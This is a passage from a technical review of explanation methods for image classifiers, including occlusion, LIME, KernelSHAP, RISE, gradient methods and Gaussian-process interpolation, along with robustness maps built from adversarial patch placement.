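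The two rates can also rank patches differently. The guitar patch has the higher rate for at least one position, but the plate patch has the higher rate for a random position. PatchMap therefore also reports the share of images that a patch fools in more than a fraction $q$ of positions. At $q=0$ this share is the rate for at least one position, and its average over all $q$ from 0 to 1 is the rate for a random position, so plotting the share against $q$ captures both rates.

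Even the smallest patches, 10 pixels wide, caused errors in at least one position on 69% and 71% of the images. Kimhi and colleagues say a patch this size covers about 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.

A more serious problem is that the reported runs cover only about 1% of the sweep the paper describes. The paper attributes the difference to batching images and leaving out placements that extend beyond the frame. But batching does not reduce the number of placements, and only 22% of them extend beyond the frame. The 110 million runs would be enough to sweep about 370 images completely, or to test a small share of the positions in every image. If the runs tested only some of the positions in each image, the true share of images with at least one harmful position is higher than reported.

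Kimhi and colleagues also tested whether vulnerable positions coincide with the object. They used DeepLab-v3+, a network that labels each pixel with an object class or as background, and put the patch where it covered the most likely object pixels. The 50-pixel plate patch fooled ResNet-50 on 46% of the images there, compared with 39% at random positions and 84% at the best position, so targeting the object gave only about a sixth of the possible increase over random placement.

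Most of the positions with the largest effect were on the object, but much of the object was not especially vulnerable. The object map may predict poorly partly because DeepLab-v3+ learned only 20 object classes, while ImageNet has 1,000. Some of the gain may come from hiding the object rather than from the pattern. Repeating the test with a plain grey square of the same size would separate the two effects.

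### Content that causes errors by its presence

Ordinary image content can also mislead a model. Covering such content raises the score for the correct class, so the content has a negative value in that class's occlusion map. Zintgraf and colleagues found negative values on the body of a cockatoo, probably because the body counted as evidence for the network's second choice, a white wolf. The cat that Rosenfeld and colleagues' detector labelled a zebra is a stronger case, because blanking the background corrected the label.

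Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for misleading content in the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with one trained to resist small misleading pixel changes. The standard network misclassified 2,140 images that the resistant one classified correctly, about 18% of its errors. Cropping these images towards the centre and enlarging the result corrected some errors, as did painting over a 2% border.

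The painted border is better evidence than the crop, because everything inside it stays the same size and in the same place. Cropping and enlarging the image moves the object relative to the network's sampling grid, which can change the label by itself. But painting also changes the transition between the image and the zero padding, so it does not completely isolate the border content. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found that some of ResNet-50's filters respond to padding.

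The choice of images also favours a positive result, because the standard network was wrong about all 2,140 and any change to them could only improve its accuracy. Cropping every image does not solve the problem, since when Zhang and colleagues applied a 2% crop to the full set, 738 of the 2,140 left the group and 873 others joined it. Leaving the group does not always mean a correction, because an image also leaves if the resistant network starts to misclassify it.

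Misleading content also occurs away from the border. Removing fine detail from the whole image corrected 31.8% of the 2,140 errors. When Zhang and colleagues transferred the fine detail to other images, the network gave those images the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail misleads the network only in combination with the rest of its own image. Which images are affected also depends on the model. For two networks of different designs, the images affected in both typically made up less than 15% of all the images affected in either.

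## Local linear models of a region's effect

Covering one region at a time reveals little about how regions combine, so a tester can cover many random combinations of regions, record the model's output for each, and fit a linear surrogate model that assigns one number to each region. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that this procedure, ordinary occlusion and several methods that use derivatives are all versions of one calculation. The methods differ mainly in which altered images the surrogate is fitted to, and that choice can determine whether a region gets a value of zero.

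### One calculation behind eight methods

The tester chooses a class $\mathcal G$ of simple functions, a distribution $Z$ of random changes $\xi$, a rule for applying a change to the image $x$, and a loss $\ell$ that measures how far a simple function $g$ is from the model $f$. The surrogate is the function with the lowest expected loss:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb E_{\xi\sim Z}\big[\ell(f,g,x,\xi)\big]$$

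The neighbourhood is the set of altered images that $Z$ produces. In all eight methods $g$ is linear, so each method gives one weight per pixel or region. The table describes each method's choices, with black as the baseline value.

| Method | Altered images | What the linear function must match | Resulting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Noise added, with its size shrinking to zero | The model's slopes | Slope at the original image |
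| SmoothGrad | Noise of a fixed size added | The model's slopes | Average slope over noisy copies |
| C-LIME | Noise of a fixed size added | The model's outputs | Same as SmoothGrad, given enough copies |
| Gradient × Input | Whole image dimmed very slightly | The model's slopes | Slope times pixel value |
| Integrated Gradients | Whole image at every brightness from black to full | The model's slopes | Average slope times pixel value |
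| LIME | Random sets of regions covered, with more weight on nearly intact images | The model's outputs | Average effect of the region in those images |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of regions covered, with Shapley weights | The model's outputs | Average change on uncovering the region, over all orders |
| Occlusion | One region covered at a time | The drop in output | That drop |

Matching slopes has a simple solution. A linear function with weights $w$ has the same slope everywhere, so for noisy copies $x_\xi$ the loss is the average of $\lVert\nabla f(x_\xi)-w\rVert^2$. The mean of the slopes minimizes it:

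$$w=\mathbb E_\xi\big[\nabla f(x_\xi)\big]$$

This is SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. Integrated Gradients instead multiplies the whole image by a random number between 0 and 1, and the chain rule then introduces a factor of the pixel value.

For KernelSHAP, a masked image with $k$ of its $M$ regions visible gets the weight

$$\pi(k)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{k}\,k\,(M-k)}$$

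This weight is infinite when $k$ is 0 or $M$, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on the fully covered image and on the intact one. The regions' values therefore add up to the difference between the model's outputs on those two images. These values are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff among players.

As Han and colleagues point out, the gradient and SmoothGrad return a linear model's weights. For the same model, methods that dim the image or cover regions return weight times pixel value, so a black pixel gets a value of zero however large its weight is, just as a black square over black fur has no effect. Methods that cover regions also compare only two states of each region. LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion would therefore miss a rise in the score at half brightness if the score returned to its original value when the region was black.

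### Two regions with the same evidence

Let $a$ and $b$ stand for two regions, such as a dog's ears, with a value of 1 when a region is visible and 0 when it is covered. Either ear is enough for the model, so its score is

$$f(a,b)=\min(1,\,a+b)$$

Both ears are visible, and the score is 1.

The gradient is 0 for each ear because the sum $a+b$ is 2, above the cap of 1, so fading one ear slightly doesn't change the score. Occlusion also gives 0, because the score stays at 1 when one ear is removed.

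A linear fit with equal weight on all four combinations gives each ear 0.5. The score is 0 when both ears are covered and 1 in the other three cases. With the left ear visible the average is 1, and with it covered the average is 0.5. The fitted function is $0.25+0.5a+0.5b$, which is wrong by 0.25 in all four cases. (Han and colleagues write their linear functions without a constant term, which would change the two weights to 2/3.)

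Each ear's Shapley value is also 0.5. If the tester uncovers the ears one at a time, the first adds 1 to the score and the second adds nothing, so each ear adds 0.5 on average over the two orders. Integrated Gradients starts from an empty image and fades both ears in together. The score rises until each ear is half visible and then stays flat, so each ear's slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, which averages to 0.5.

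All of these values are correct, but they measure different effects. Occlusion gives the effect of losing this ear alone, so it suits someone who wants to know whether a sticker over one ear would change the label. The gradient gives the effect of a tiny change. The linear fit gives the ear's average effect when the other ear is equally likely to be visible or covered. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients divide up the total difference in the model's output between the intact and the empty image, so they suit a tester who wants to know where the evidence came from.

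A reader cannot tell from a value of 0.5 that the ears are interchangeable. The next table compares three scores that are each 1 when both regions are visible and 0 when both are covered.

| Score | Gradient | Occlusion | Equal-weight fit, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1,a+b)$: either region is enough | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(a+b)/2$: each region adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
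| $\max(0,a+b-1)$: the model needs both | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The gradient and occlusion distinguish the three cases, but their values add up to the true total of 1 only in the middle row, where the effects are additive. The methods in the last column divide the total correctly in all three cases but do not distinguish between the cases.

A surrogate with a term for each pair of regions can do both. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, fit one to CLIP's similarity score between an image and a caption:

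$$\hat f(V)=e_0+\sum_{i\in V}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq V}e_{ij}$$

where $V$ is the set of visible image patches and words. For the interchangeable ears, $e_a=e_b=1$ and $e_{ab}=-1$. If the model needs both regions, the single terms are 0 and the pair term is $+1$.

The tester also sets the probability $p$ that each patch or word stays visible in the masked inputs. Baniecki and colleagues prove that the single value for token $i$ in a purely linear fit would then be

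$$e_i+p\sum_{j\ne i}e_{ij}$$

For the ears this is $1-p$. It equals 0.5 at $p=0.5$, as in the equal-weight fit, and falls towards 0, the occlusion result, as $p$ approaches 1. For two regions that the model needs together, the value is $p$, which rises from 0.5 to 1 over the same range. The methods therefore disagree because they leave different amounts of the rest of the image visible when the tester covers a region.

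In Baniecki and colleagues' tests on COCO and ImageNet images, surrogates with pair terms did better than maps with one value per token. But an image with 196 patches and a caption with 30 tokens together have 25,425 pairs, so by default the method ranks the tokens by their single values and keeps only the pairs among the top 72, which leaves 2,556. This shortcut could discard the pairs that matter. When $p$ is close to 1, two interchangeable regions both have single values near zero, so the method would drop them before estimating their pair term.

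### Which masked images LIME uses

The regions that LIME covers are usually a few dozen superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. According to *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), the usual weight for an image with $k$ regions covered is

$$e^{-k^2/\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the kernel width. The same paper warns that LIME can give weight to a suppressor, an input that carries no information about the class but helps the model cancel out noise. A patch of road that a network uses to correct for the lighting could get a high value for this reason, although it contains no part of the object.

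Changing only the width $\sigma$ can change LIME's answer. In the two-ear example, without the usual penalty on large weights, LIME gives each ear a weight of 0.06 when $\sigma=1$ and 0.5 when $\sigma$ is very large. SmoothGrad depends on its noise in the same way. If the score formula also applies outside the range from 0 to 1, SmoothGrad gives each ear a value of 0.08 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the value approaches 0.5 as the noise grows.

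With many regions, a narrow kernel does not make LIME local, because the sample is very unlikely to contain the nearly intact images that the kernel weights most heavily. By default, each region has an even chance of being covered. In an image with 50 regions, 25 are covered on average, and the chance that five or fewer are covered is about one in 475 million. The surrogate therefore describes the model's behaviour on half-covered images. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, images of this kind led ResNet-50 to predict mazes and crossword puzzles.

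The Shapley weights instead favour masks that cover very few regions or nearly all of them. With 50 regions, the masks that cover exactly one have about 13 times the total weight of those that cover 25. The masks that leave only one region visible have the same total weight as those that cover one, so nearly blank images also strongly influence the result. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) applies KernelSHAP with 500 masked versions per image to a transformer with 32-pixel patches, and describes the results as high in quality but says they take a lot of computation.

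Testers can measure how well a surrogate fits its own neighbourhood by comparing its predictions with the model's outputs on masked images left out of the fit. Han and colleagues know of no LIME implementation that does this, so a surrogate may have overfit a small sample. The fit also varies greatly between problems. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), which uses tabular data, not images, LIME's linear function accounted for 89% of the variance in the model's outputs on a diabetes dataset but only 30% on California house prices. A map of LIME weights looks equally convincing whether the fit is good or poor, so testers should publish the fit with the map.

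### The no-free-lunch theorem

Even a surrogate that fits its neighbourhood perfectly can fail outside it. Han and colleagues prove this in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. They first define the distance between the model and the class of simple functions as the smallest worst-case loss that any simple function can achieve over all possible inputs:

$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \max_{x'}\ \ell(f,g,x')$$

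The theorem then states that no matter how small the loss of a surrogate $g^*$ is in its own neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood of the same image is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$.

The proof uses the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ where the surrogate's loss is largest. By the definition of $d$, every simple function has a loss of at least $d$ somewhere, so the surrogate's loss at $x_{\text{adv}}$ is at least $d$. The new neighbourhood is the line segment from the original image to $x_{\text{adv}}$. Since it contains $x_{\text{adv}}$, the surrogate's largest loss in this neighbourhood is at least $d$.

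In the two-ear example, if the loss is the absolute error and the linear function can include a constant term, the distance $d$ is 0.25, which the equal-weight fit achieves. The gradient at the intact image gives a different surrogate, the constant 1. This surrogate is exact whenever $a+b$ is at least 1, which includes every case with only one ear covered, but it predicts 1 even when both ears are covered and the true score is 0.

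The surrogate can still be accurate in the neighbourhood where the tester fitted it. A tester who only wants to know what happens when one ear disappears can rely on the constant surrogate completely. The theorem also does not give the distance to the failure. The input $x_{\text{adv}}$ might be a noise pattern that no camera would record, and the surrogate might be accurate along most of the line that leads to it. If the model is itself linear, $d$ is zero and the theorem does not imply any failure.

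It is mainly useful for judging comparisons between methods. Han and colleagues explained 100 predictions of a network trained on life expectancy data, then altered the features that each method had ranked as least important. The best methods were those whose alterations changed the predictions least. These were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input when the features were set to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad when noise was added. A benchmark that scores image maps by deleting regions will likewise tend to favour methods that delete regions.

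### When a gradient carries information about other images

A surrogate that fails somewhere may still be useful on a particular new image. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) studied when a local explanation reduces uncertainty about what the model does with other inputs.

They start from a set of functions that the model might be. Learning the model's output at $x$ leaves the functions that agree with that output, and learning the explanation leaves a smaller set. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the smaller set also has a lower Rademacher complexity. This quantity measures how well a set of functions can match random labels:

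$$R_n(\mathcal F)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\right]$$

where the $x_i$ are random inputs and each $\sigma_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. If the remaining functions match random labels as well as before, the explanation has not narrowed down the model's behaviour on other inputs in this sense.

If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, its gradient at $x$ is not informative. To prove this, Günther and colleagues take a function that matches the random labels well and bend it in a tiny area around $x$ until its slope there equals the reported gradient. Its values at the other inputs stay the same, so requiring the function to have that gradient does not make the labels harder to match.

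The same is true of functions that stay within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of a straight line but may have steep, tiny wiggles. The gradient at one point could reflect only a wiggle. If the noise in SmoothGrad has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the functions extend over all inputs, the wiggles can shift each of its values by at most about $0.8\,\varepsilon/\sigma$, however steep they are. SmoothGrad can then recover the overall slope by using a wider neighbourhood.

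Gradients are informative if the model meets two smoothness conditions:

$$\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert\le\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lVert\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(x')\rVert\le\beta\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

for all inputs $x$ and $x'$. The slopes must have a limit, and so must the rate at which they change. A limit on the slopes alone is not enough. The second condition also bounds the error of the linear prediction by $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2$, which grows quickly with the size of the alteration. Changing 2,500 pixels, as when a tester covers a 50-pixel square, gives a bound 2,500 times as large as changing one pixel by the same amount.

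The score for the two ears does not meet the second condition, because its slope jumps from 1 to 0 where $a+b=1$. Many networks have similar kinks. The other route is to report the gradient at one image together with a guarantee that, within a radius $r$ of that image, slopes change by at most $\delta$ times the distance. Günther and colleagues prove that this combined explanation is informative for every differentiable function with limited slopes. Such a guarantee is hard to get for a large network, because checking a sample of nearby images does not rule out a kink between them.

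Shapley values are not informative in general, even though they depend on a much larger part of the input space. Günther and colleagues prove that they are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the depth is limited and $n$ is large enough. They also construct a case in which the real data lie on a line through the input space. Functions that agree on all the real data can have different Shapley values, because the calculation also uses outputs off the line. Covered photographs raise the same problem, because a network's response to them may have little to do with its response to the photographs it will actually receive.

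The theorems cover tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to future work. A trained network is also not an arbitrary function, and it may be smooth enough that a gradient is more useful in practice than the negative results suggest. But the tester needs other evidence of that smoothness, because the gradient does not provide it.

### Surrogates that are not linear

If a linear surrogate fits badly, the tester can try a more flexible one. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, use splines built from hinge functions, which are zero up to some threshold and then rise in a straight line. They measure fit as the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted probability over 50,000 altered inputs. Their comparison includes LEMON, a linear method that samples directly from the intended neighbourhood, whereas LIME samples widely and then reweights the samples.

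The table shows their results for a neural network on a dataset of wines with 13 features. The width sets the size of the neighbourhood, and 2.7 is LIME's default for this number of features.

| Width | LIME | LEMON | Splines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| 2.7 | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| 4.0 | 0.811 | 0.339 | 0.203 |

In the smallest neighbourhood, a linear function is as good as the splines if the samples come from the right place. At the default width, LIME does no better than always guessing a probability of 0.5, which can never be wrong by more than 0.5, and at a width of 4.0 it does much worse. Averaged over all the tests, the splines had 65% less error than LIME, while LEMON, which is also linear, had 47% less. Better sampling therefore accounts for most of the improvement.

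The benefit of the splines may not carry over to masked images. Each region is either masked or visible, and a straight line can pass through any two points, so a single region's effect has no curve for a hinge function to capture. A linear surrogate can fail on masked images only when one region's effect depends on whether others are masked, so a better surrogate needs terms for these interactions.

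Bhattacharya, Poorjam and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-free Post-hoc Explainability Using Distillation Aided Learnable Approach*, built a nonlinear surrogate for images. They fit a small network, the student, to a classifier's responses to 6,000 masked versions of one image. A second small network learns a mask that dims parts of the input before the student receives it, and the learned mask serves as the map. In the best version, training also penalizes the networks if the student can still reproduce the classifier's scores from the parts the mask removes.

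Bhattacharya and colleagues tested the method, DAX, on 1,321 PASCAL VOC images that a vision transformer had classified correctly. They compared each map with a hand-drawn outline of the object. DAX averaged an IoU of 34.1%, compared with 26.8% for LIME, 28.5% for occlusion and 31.1% for RISE, which averages the model's scores over random masks. With other settings, the same version of DAX scored as low as 30.5%. Part of its lead also came from better regions, which it took from the Segment Anything model, a network that outlines objects. With an ordinary segmentation method, DAX scored at most 32.5%.

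IoU measures how much a map overlaps a human outline, not how well the surrogate fits the classifier. If a network recognized boats by the water around them, an accurate map would highlight the water and score badly. A deletion test comes closer to measuring fit, because it covers the regions in the map's order of importance and tracks how quickly the classifier's score falls. The area under the resulting curve was 0.302 for DAX and 0.340 for LIME, where lower is better. The deletion test checks whether the map ranks regions correctly, but not whether the surrogate predicts the size of their effects.

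When Bhattacharya and colleagues applied LIME to the nonlinear student instead of the classifier, IoU was 26.4%, almost the same as LIME's score on the classifier. This suggests that the student copied the classifier fairly well, and that the improvement came from replacing LIME's linear weights with the learned mask.

### Exact scores for each location

For some classifiers, a tester can split the output into contributions from different locations without fitting a surrogate. Many networks end by averaging the features from all $N$ cells of their final grid, a step known as global average pooling, and then apply a linear layer to get the class scores. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, uses the fact that averaging and a linear layer can change places. If $h_u$ is the feature vector at cell $u$, and $\theta_c$ and $b_c$ are the linear layer's weights and constant for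 class $c$, then

$$s_c=\theta_c\cdot\Big(\frac1N\sum_u h_u\Big)+b_c=\frac1N\sum_u Z_c(u),\qquad Z_c(u)=\theta_c\cdot h_u+b_c$$

The class score is exactly the average of the local scores $Z_c(u)$, and one run of the network computes all of them. The averaging holds only for raw scores, because softmax is nonlinear. If the last layers are nonlinear, the tester can still apply them to each cell, but the results no longer average to the network's output.

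The local scores can explain why a classifier misses a small object. Suppose a dog fills 4 cells of a 7 by 7 grid. In those cells "dog" scores 12 and "grass" scores 0, while in the other 45 cells "dog" scores 0 and "grass" scores 3. Averaged over all 49 cells, the scores are 0.98 for "dog" and 2.76 for "grass", so the network outputs "grass" even though "dog" has by far the higher score in the cells the dog fills.

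Karjauv found signs of this in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. MaxViT, a vision transformer, labelled 23.3% of the images correctly, but in 56.9% at least one cell had the correct class as its highest score. The comparison favours the cells, because one correct cell is enough and the network has no label for a cell with nothing in it, so some of the matches are probably accidental.

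A cell's score also reflects more than the pixels in that part of the image. Karjauv tested this on ImageNet photographs with boxes drawn around the object, and counted a cell as background only if it overlapped no box. The table shows how often at least one background cell predicted the object's class, before and after Karjauv covered the object. It also gives the share of object cells that predicted the right class.

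| Network | Object cells correct | Images with the class in a background cell | Same, object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 33.7% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 44.0% | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 58.3% | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 75.2% | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT (transformer) | 77.3% | 90.3% | 37.9% |

In the two transformers, the rate fell from about 90% to 36–38%. The background pixels had not changed, so their cells must have carried information about the object. Attention spreads such information between patch tokens, and large receptive fields have a similar effect in convolutional networks. Karjauv describes the drop as less sharp in convolutional networks. ResNet-50 lost only 17% of its original rate, but EfficientNet lost 56%, nearly as much as Swin's 60%.

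The covering itself also affects the predictions of distant cells. Karjauv used an image generator to remove a garden spider from one photograph, and the cells on the web correctly predicted "spider web". Covering the place where the spider had been then made some of those cells switch to "garden spider", although the image no longer contained one. The rates with the object covered may therefore be partly due to the covering itself rather than the object's absence.

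Exact local scores thus do not replace an occlusion map. If a tester covers the region under cell $u$, the class score falls by

$$S_c(u)=\frac1N\sum_v\big[Z_c(v;x)-Z_c(v;x_{\setminus u})\big]$$

where the sum runs over every cell of the grid. Cell $u$'s share of the original score is only $Z_c(u;x)/N$. The two are sure to agree only if covering the region sets that cell's own score to zero and leaves all the other cells unchanged, and Karjauv's results show that other cells often do change.

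## Interpolating a smooth map from sampled positions

A linear surrogate gives one number for each region the tester marked out in advance. A tester who instead measures the model at scattered positions, by covering squares of the image or pasting in an object, needs a rule for estimating the values between them. Every such rule assumes that the model behaves similarly at nearby positions. The rules differ in the distance over which they apply this assumption and in whether they include an estimate of uncertainty.

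### Nearest values, ramps and random masks

Suppose a tester measures a response of 0.1 at one position and 0.7 at another position 40 pixels to the right. The response could be an error rate or a drop in confidence. The simplest rule gives each untested position the value of the nearest tested one, so the map reads 0.1 for 20 pixels and then jumps to 0.7. Bilinear interpolation replaces the jump with a ramp. Inside a grid cell with measurements $f_{00}, f_{10}, f_{01}, f_{11}$ at its corners, the estimate is

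$$\hat f(a,b)=(1-a)(1-b)f_{00}+a(1-b)f_{10}+(1-a)b\,f_{01}+ab\,f_{11}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the fractions of the way across and down the cell. Halfway between the tester's two positions, this gives 0.4.

Neither rule can produce a value above the highest measurement or below the lowest, so a blind spot between tested positions does not appear in the map. The ramp also makes the map look more detailed than it is.

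Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, smooth the masks instead of the map. Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid whose cells are visible or hidden with equal probability. Bilinear interpolation enlarges it to the size of the image, which gives the hidden areas soft edges, and a random shift of up to one cell (32 pixels) varies where the edges fall. The tester runs the model on $N$ masked images and averages the scores:

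$$R(u)=\frac{1}{\mathbb E[M]\,N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x\odot M_i)\,M_i(u)$$

Here $M_i(u)$ is the visibility of pixel $u$ in mask $i$, from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb E[M]$ is its average. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, if we ignore the masks' soft edges, $R(u)$ is the model's average score over the masked images in which $u$ is visible.

An irrelevant pixel therefore gets the average score rather than zero. In the example of the two interchangeable ears, the average over the four combinations is 0.75, so a patch of background gets that value and each ear gets 1. *BOREx* (Kikuchi, Uchida and colleagues, 2022) uses a corrected version that subtracts the average score when the pixel is hidden. The background then gets 0 and each ear 0.5, the same as in a linear fit with equal weights. Given enough masks, the correction only shifts and rescales the map, so the pixels keep their order of importance.

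Petsiuk and colleagues tested RISE with the deletion test and its counterpart, insertion, which starts from a blurred image and restores pixels in order of importance. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The number of runs for the sliding square follows from its size and stride.

| Method | Runs per image | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
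| Sliding square, 64 pixels, stride 8 | 441 | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE scored best on both tests, but it ran the model 18 times as often as the sliding square and eight times as often as LIME, so the comparison does not show which method would score best with the same number of runs. Insertion and deletion both check only how a method ranks the pixels, not the size of their effects.

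Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling leaves noise in some maps. Part of this noise doesn't depend on the model. A model that returned a confidence of 0.9 for every masked image should produce a flat map, but chance makes some pixels visible in slightly more than half of the masks and others in slightly fewer. With 8,000 masks, the map's values would vary by about 0.01 from pixel to pixel. Dividing by each pixel's actual total visibility, instead of its expected total, would remove this part of the noise.

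### Gaussian process regression

A Gaussian process gives an estimate and a variance at every untested position. It treats the responses at any set of positions as a draw from one joint normal distribution. The tester has to supply a prior mean $m(u)$, which is the response to expect before any measurement, and a covariance function, which sets how closely the responses at two positions go together. A common choice is

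$$k(u,u')=v\,\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert u-u'\rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where $v$ is the prior variance and $\ell$ the length-scale. Two positions one length-scale apart have a correlation of 0.61. At two length-scales it is 0.14, and at three it is 0.01.

Let $y$ be the list of measured responses, $\mathbf m$ their prior means, $K$ the matrix of covariances between tested positions, and $k_u$ the list of covariances between $u$ and each tested position. If the measurements have a noise variance of $\tau^2$, the estimate and its variance are

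$$\mu(u)=m(u)+k_u^\top(K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}(y-\mathbf m)$$

$$\sigma^2(u)=k(u,u)-k_u^\top(K+\tau^2 I)^{-1}k_u$$

In the example with responses of 0.1 and 0.7, take a length-scale of 20 pixels, a prior mean of zero, a prior variance of 1 and no noise. The point halfway between is 20 pixels from each tested position, so its covariance with each is $e^{-1/2}=0.607$. The tested positions are 40 pixels apart, so their covariance is $e^{-2}=0.135$. By symmetry, both measurements get the same weight, and the formulas reduce to

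$$w=\frac{0.607}{1+0.135}=0.534$$

$$\mu=0.534\times(0.1+0.7)=0.43,\qquad \sigma^2=1-2\times0.534\times0.607=0.35$$

When the covariance function is fixed, the variance depends only on where the tester measured, not on the responses. If the tester had measured 0.4 at both positions, the estimate and variance halfway between them would not have changed. An abrupt step between the two positions, such as the edge of a blind band, therefore does not raise the variance.

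The length-scale has a large effect on the result, as the table shows for the same two measurements.

| Length-scale | Estimate halfway | Variance halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pixels | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| 20 pixels | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 40 pixels | 0.44 | 0.03 |

At a length-scale of 10 pixels, both measurements have lost most of their influence halfway between them, so the estimate there falls back towards the prior mean of zero. On an error map, a prior mean of zero means assuming that the model makes no mistakes at untested positions. The model's overall error rate is a safer prior mean.

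The prior variance also affects the width of the interval. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval at the halfway point runs from −0.74 to 1.59, which is useless because it includes every possible error rate. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate stays at 0.43 and the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.78.

Testers often fit the length-scale to the measurements, so the responses can affect the variance indirectly. A sharp change in the responses tends to shorten the length-scale, which raises the uncertainty over the whole frame, including the parts where the model behaves smoothly. *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates* (Booth and Renganathan, 2025) describes this limitation for surfaces with stark transitions. One remedy is a deep Gaussian process, which stretches some parts of the input space and compresses others before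 applying the covariance function.

### Choosing the next region to cover

With a Gaussian process, a tester can use the results so far to decide where to measure next. Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman (2020) did this for occlusion maps in *Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation*. An earlier method by Burke covered random positions with squares of one size. In the new version, the Gaussian process takes a grey square's row, column and width as inputs and interpolates the drop in the class probability when that square covers part of the image. The map shows the estimated drop at each position, averaged over the widths.

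After each run, the method updates the Gaussian process and picks the position and width with the highest expected improvement. If $y^*$ is the largest drop so far, the standard form for finding a maximum is

$$\mathrm{EI}(u)=(\mu(u)-y^*)\,\Phi(Z)+\sigma(u)\,\varphi(Z),\qquad Z=\frac{\mu(u)-y^*}{\sigma(u)}$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal. This is the average amount by which the next measurement would exceed $y^*$, counting any result below $y^*$ as zero. It is high where the estimate is high or uncertain.

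A search of this kind is a poor way to make a map that is accurate everywhere. In the worked example, the variance is 0.63 both at a point 20 pixels to the left of the position that scored 0.1 and at a point 20 pixels to the right of the one that scored 0.7. A tester who only wanted to reduce uncertainty would have no reason to prefer either point, but the expected improvement is 0.08 at the first and 0.20 at the second. As the search continues, it places more of its runs around the peak and leaves the low-scoring areas thinly sampled. Those areas matter in an error map because a tester would conclude that the model is safe there.

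Mokuwe and colleagues took 200 measurements per image on 500 ImageNet photographs, using VGG-16 and squares of eight widths from 50 to 150 pixels. They compare this with an exhaustive search of every width at every pixel of a 224×224 image, which would take 401,408 runs. Few testers would search that finely, and moving the same eight squares in steps of 16 pixels would take about 1,600 runs.

The 200 measurements are also sparse relative to the length-scale of 12 in the study's covariance function. Spread evenly over positions and widths, they would be about 30 pixels apart. If the length-scale is in pixels, the assumed correlation at that distance is about 0.06. Most of the map would then stay close to the prior mean, except where the search had concentrated its measurements.

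To score the maps, Mokuwe and colleagues divided the total value inside the object's labelled box by the total over the whole image. Their method scored higher than exhaustive search and about as well as methods that use the network's gradients. The interpolated map is supposed to approximate the exhaustive one, so the higher score means either that the two maps differ or that the exhaustive search used a coarse grid. A map that stays near zero away from the object scores well whether or not the model ignores the background. Only measurements at held-out positions could show how accurate the interpolation is.

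### Refining an existing map

Kikuchi and colleagues extended the method in BOREx, which starts from a map made by another method, such as RISE, and uses it as the prior mean. They also changed the measurement because covering one goldfish in a photograph of several hardly affects the model's confidence, so the drop is nearly the same everywhere and the map is uninformative. For each square, BOREx runs the model once on the square's contents alone and once on everything else, then subtracts the second score from the first.

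With two interchangeable ears, a square over one ear scores $1-1=0$, because either ear is enough. A square over the background scores $0-1=-1$. Ordinary occlusion gives 0 in both cases, so the extra run is needed to distinguish the ears from the background. BOREx also weights each result by the inverse of the square's area. A square three times as wide therefore counts one ninth as much, and the detail comes mostly from small squares.

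Kikuchi and colleagues tested BOREx on PASCAL VOC photographs with ResNet-152. Starting from RISE maps, BOREx improved the insertion score and the overlap with labelled boxes, but not the deletion score. Starting from Grad-CAM++, a gradient-based method, it improved insertion and deletion but not the overlap. The study reports these results as significance tests, with $p$ below 0.001 for every improvement. These tests do not measure how large the improvements are.

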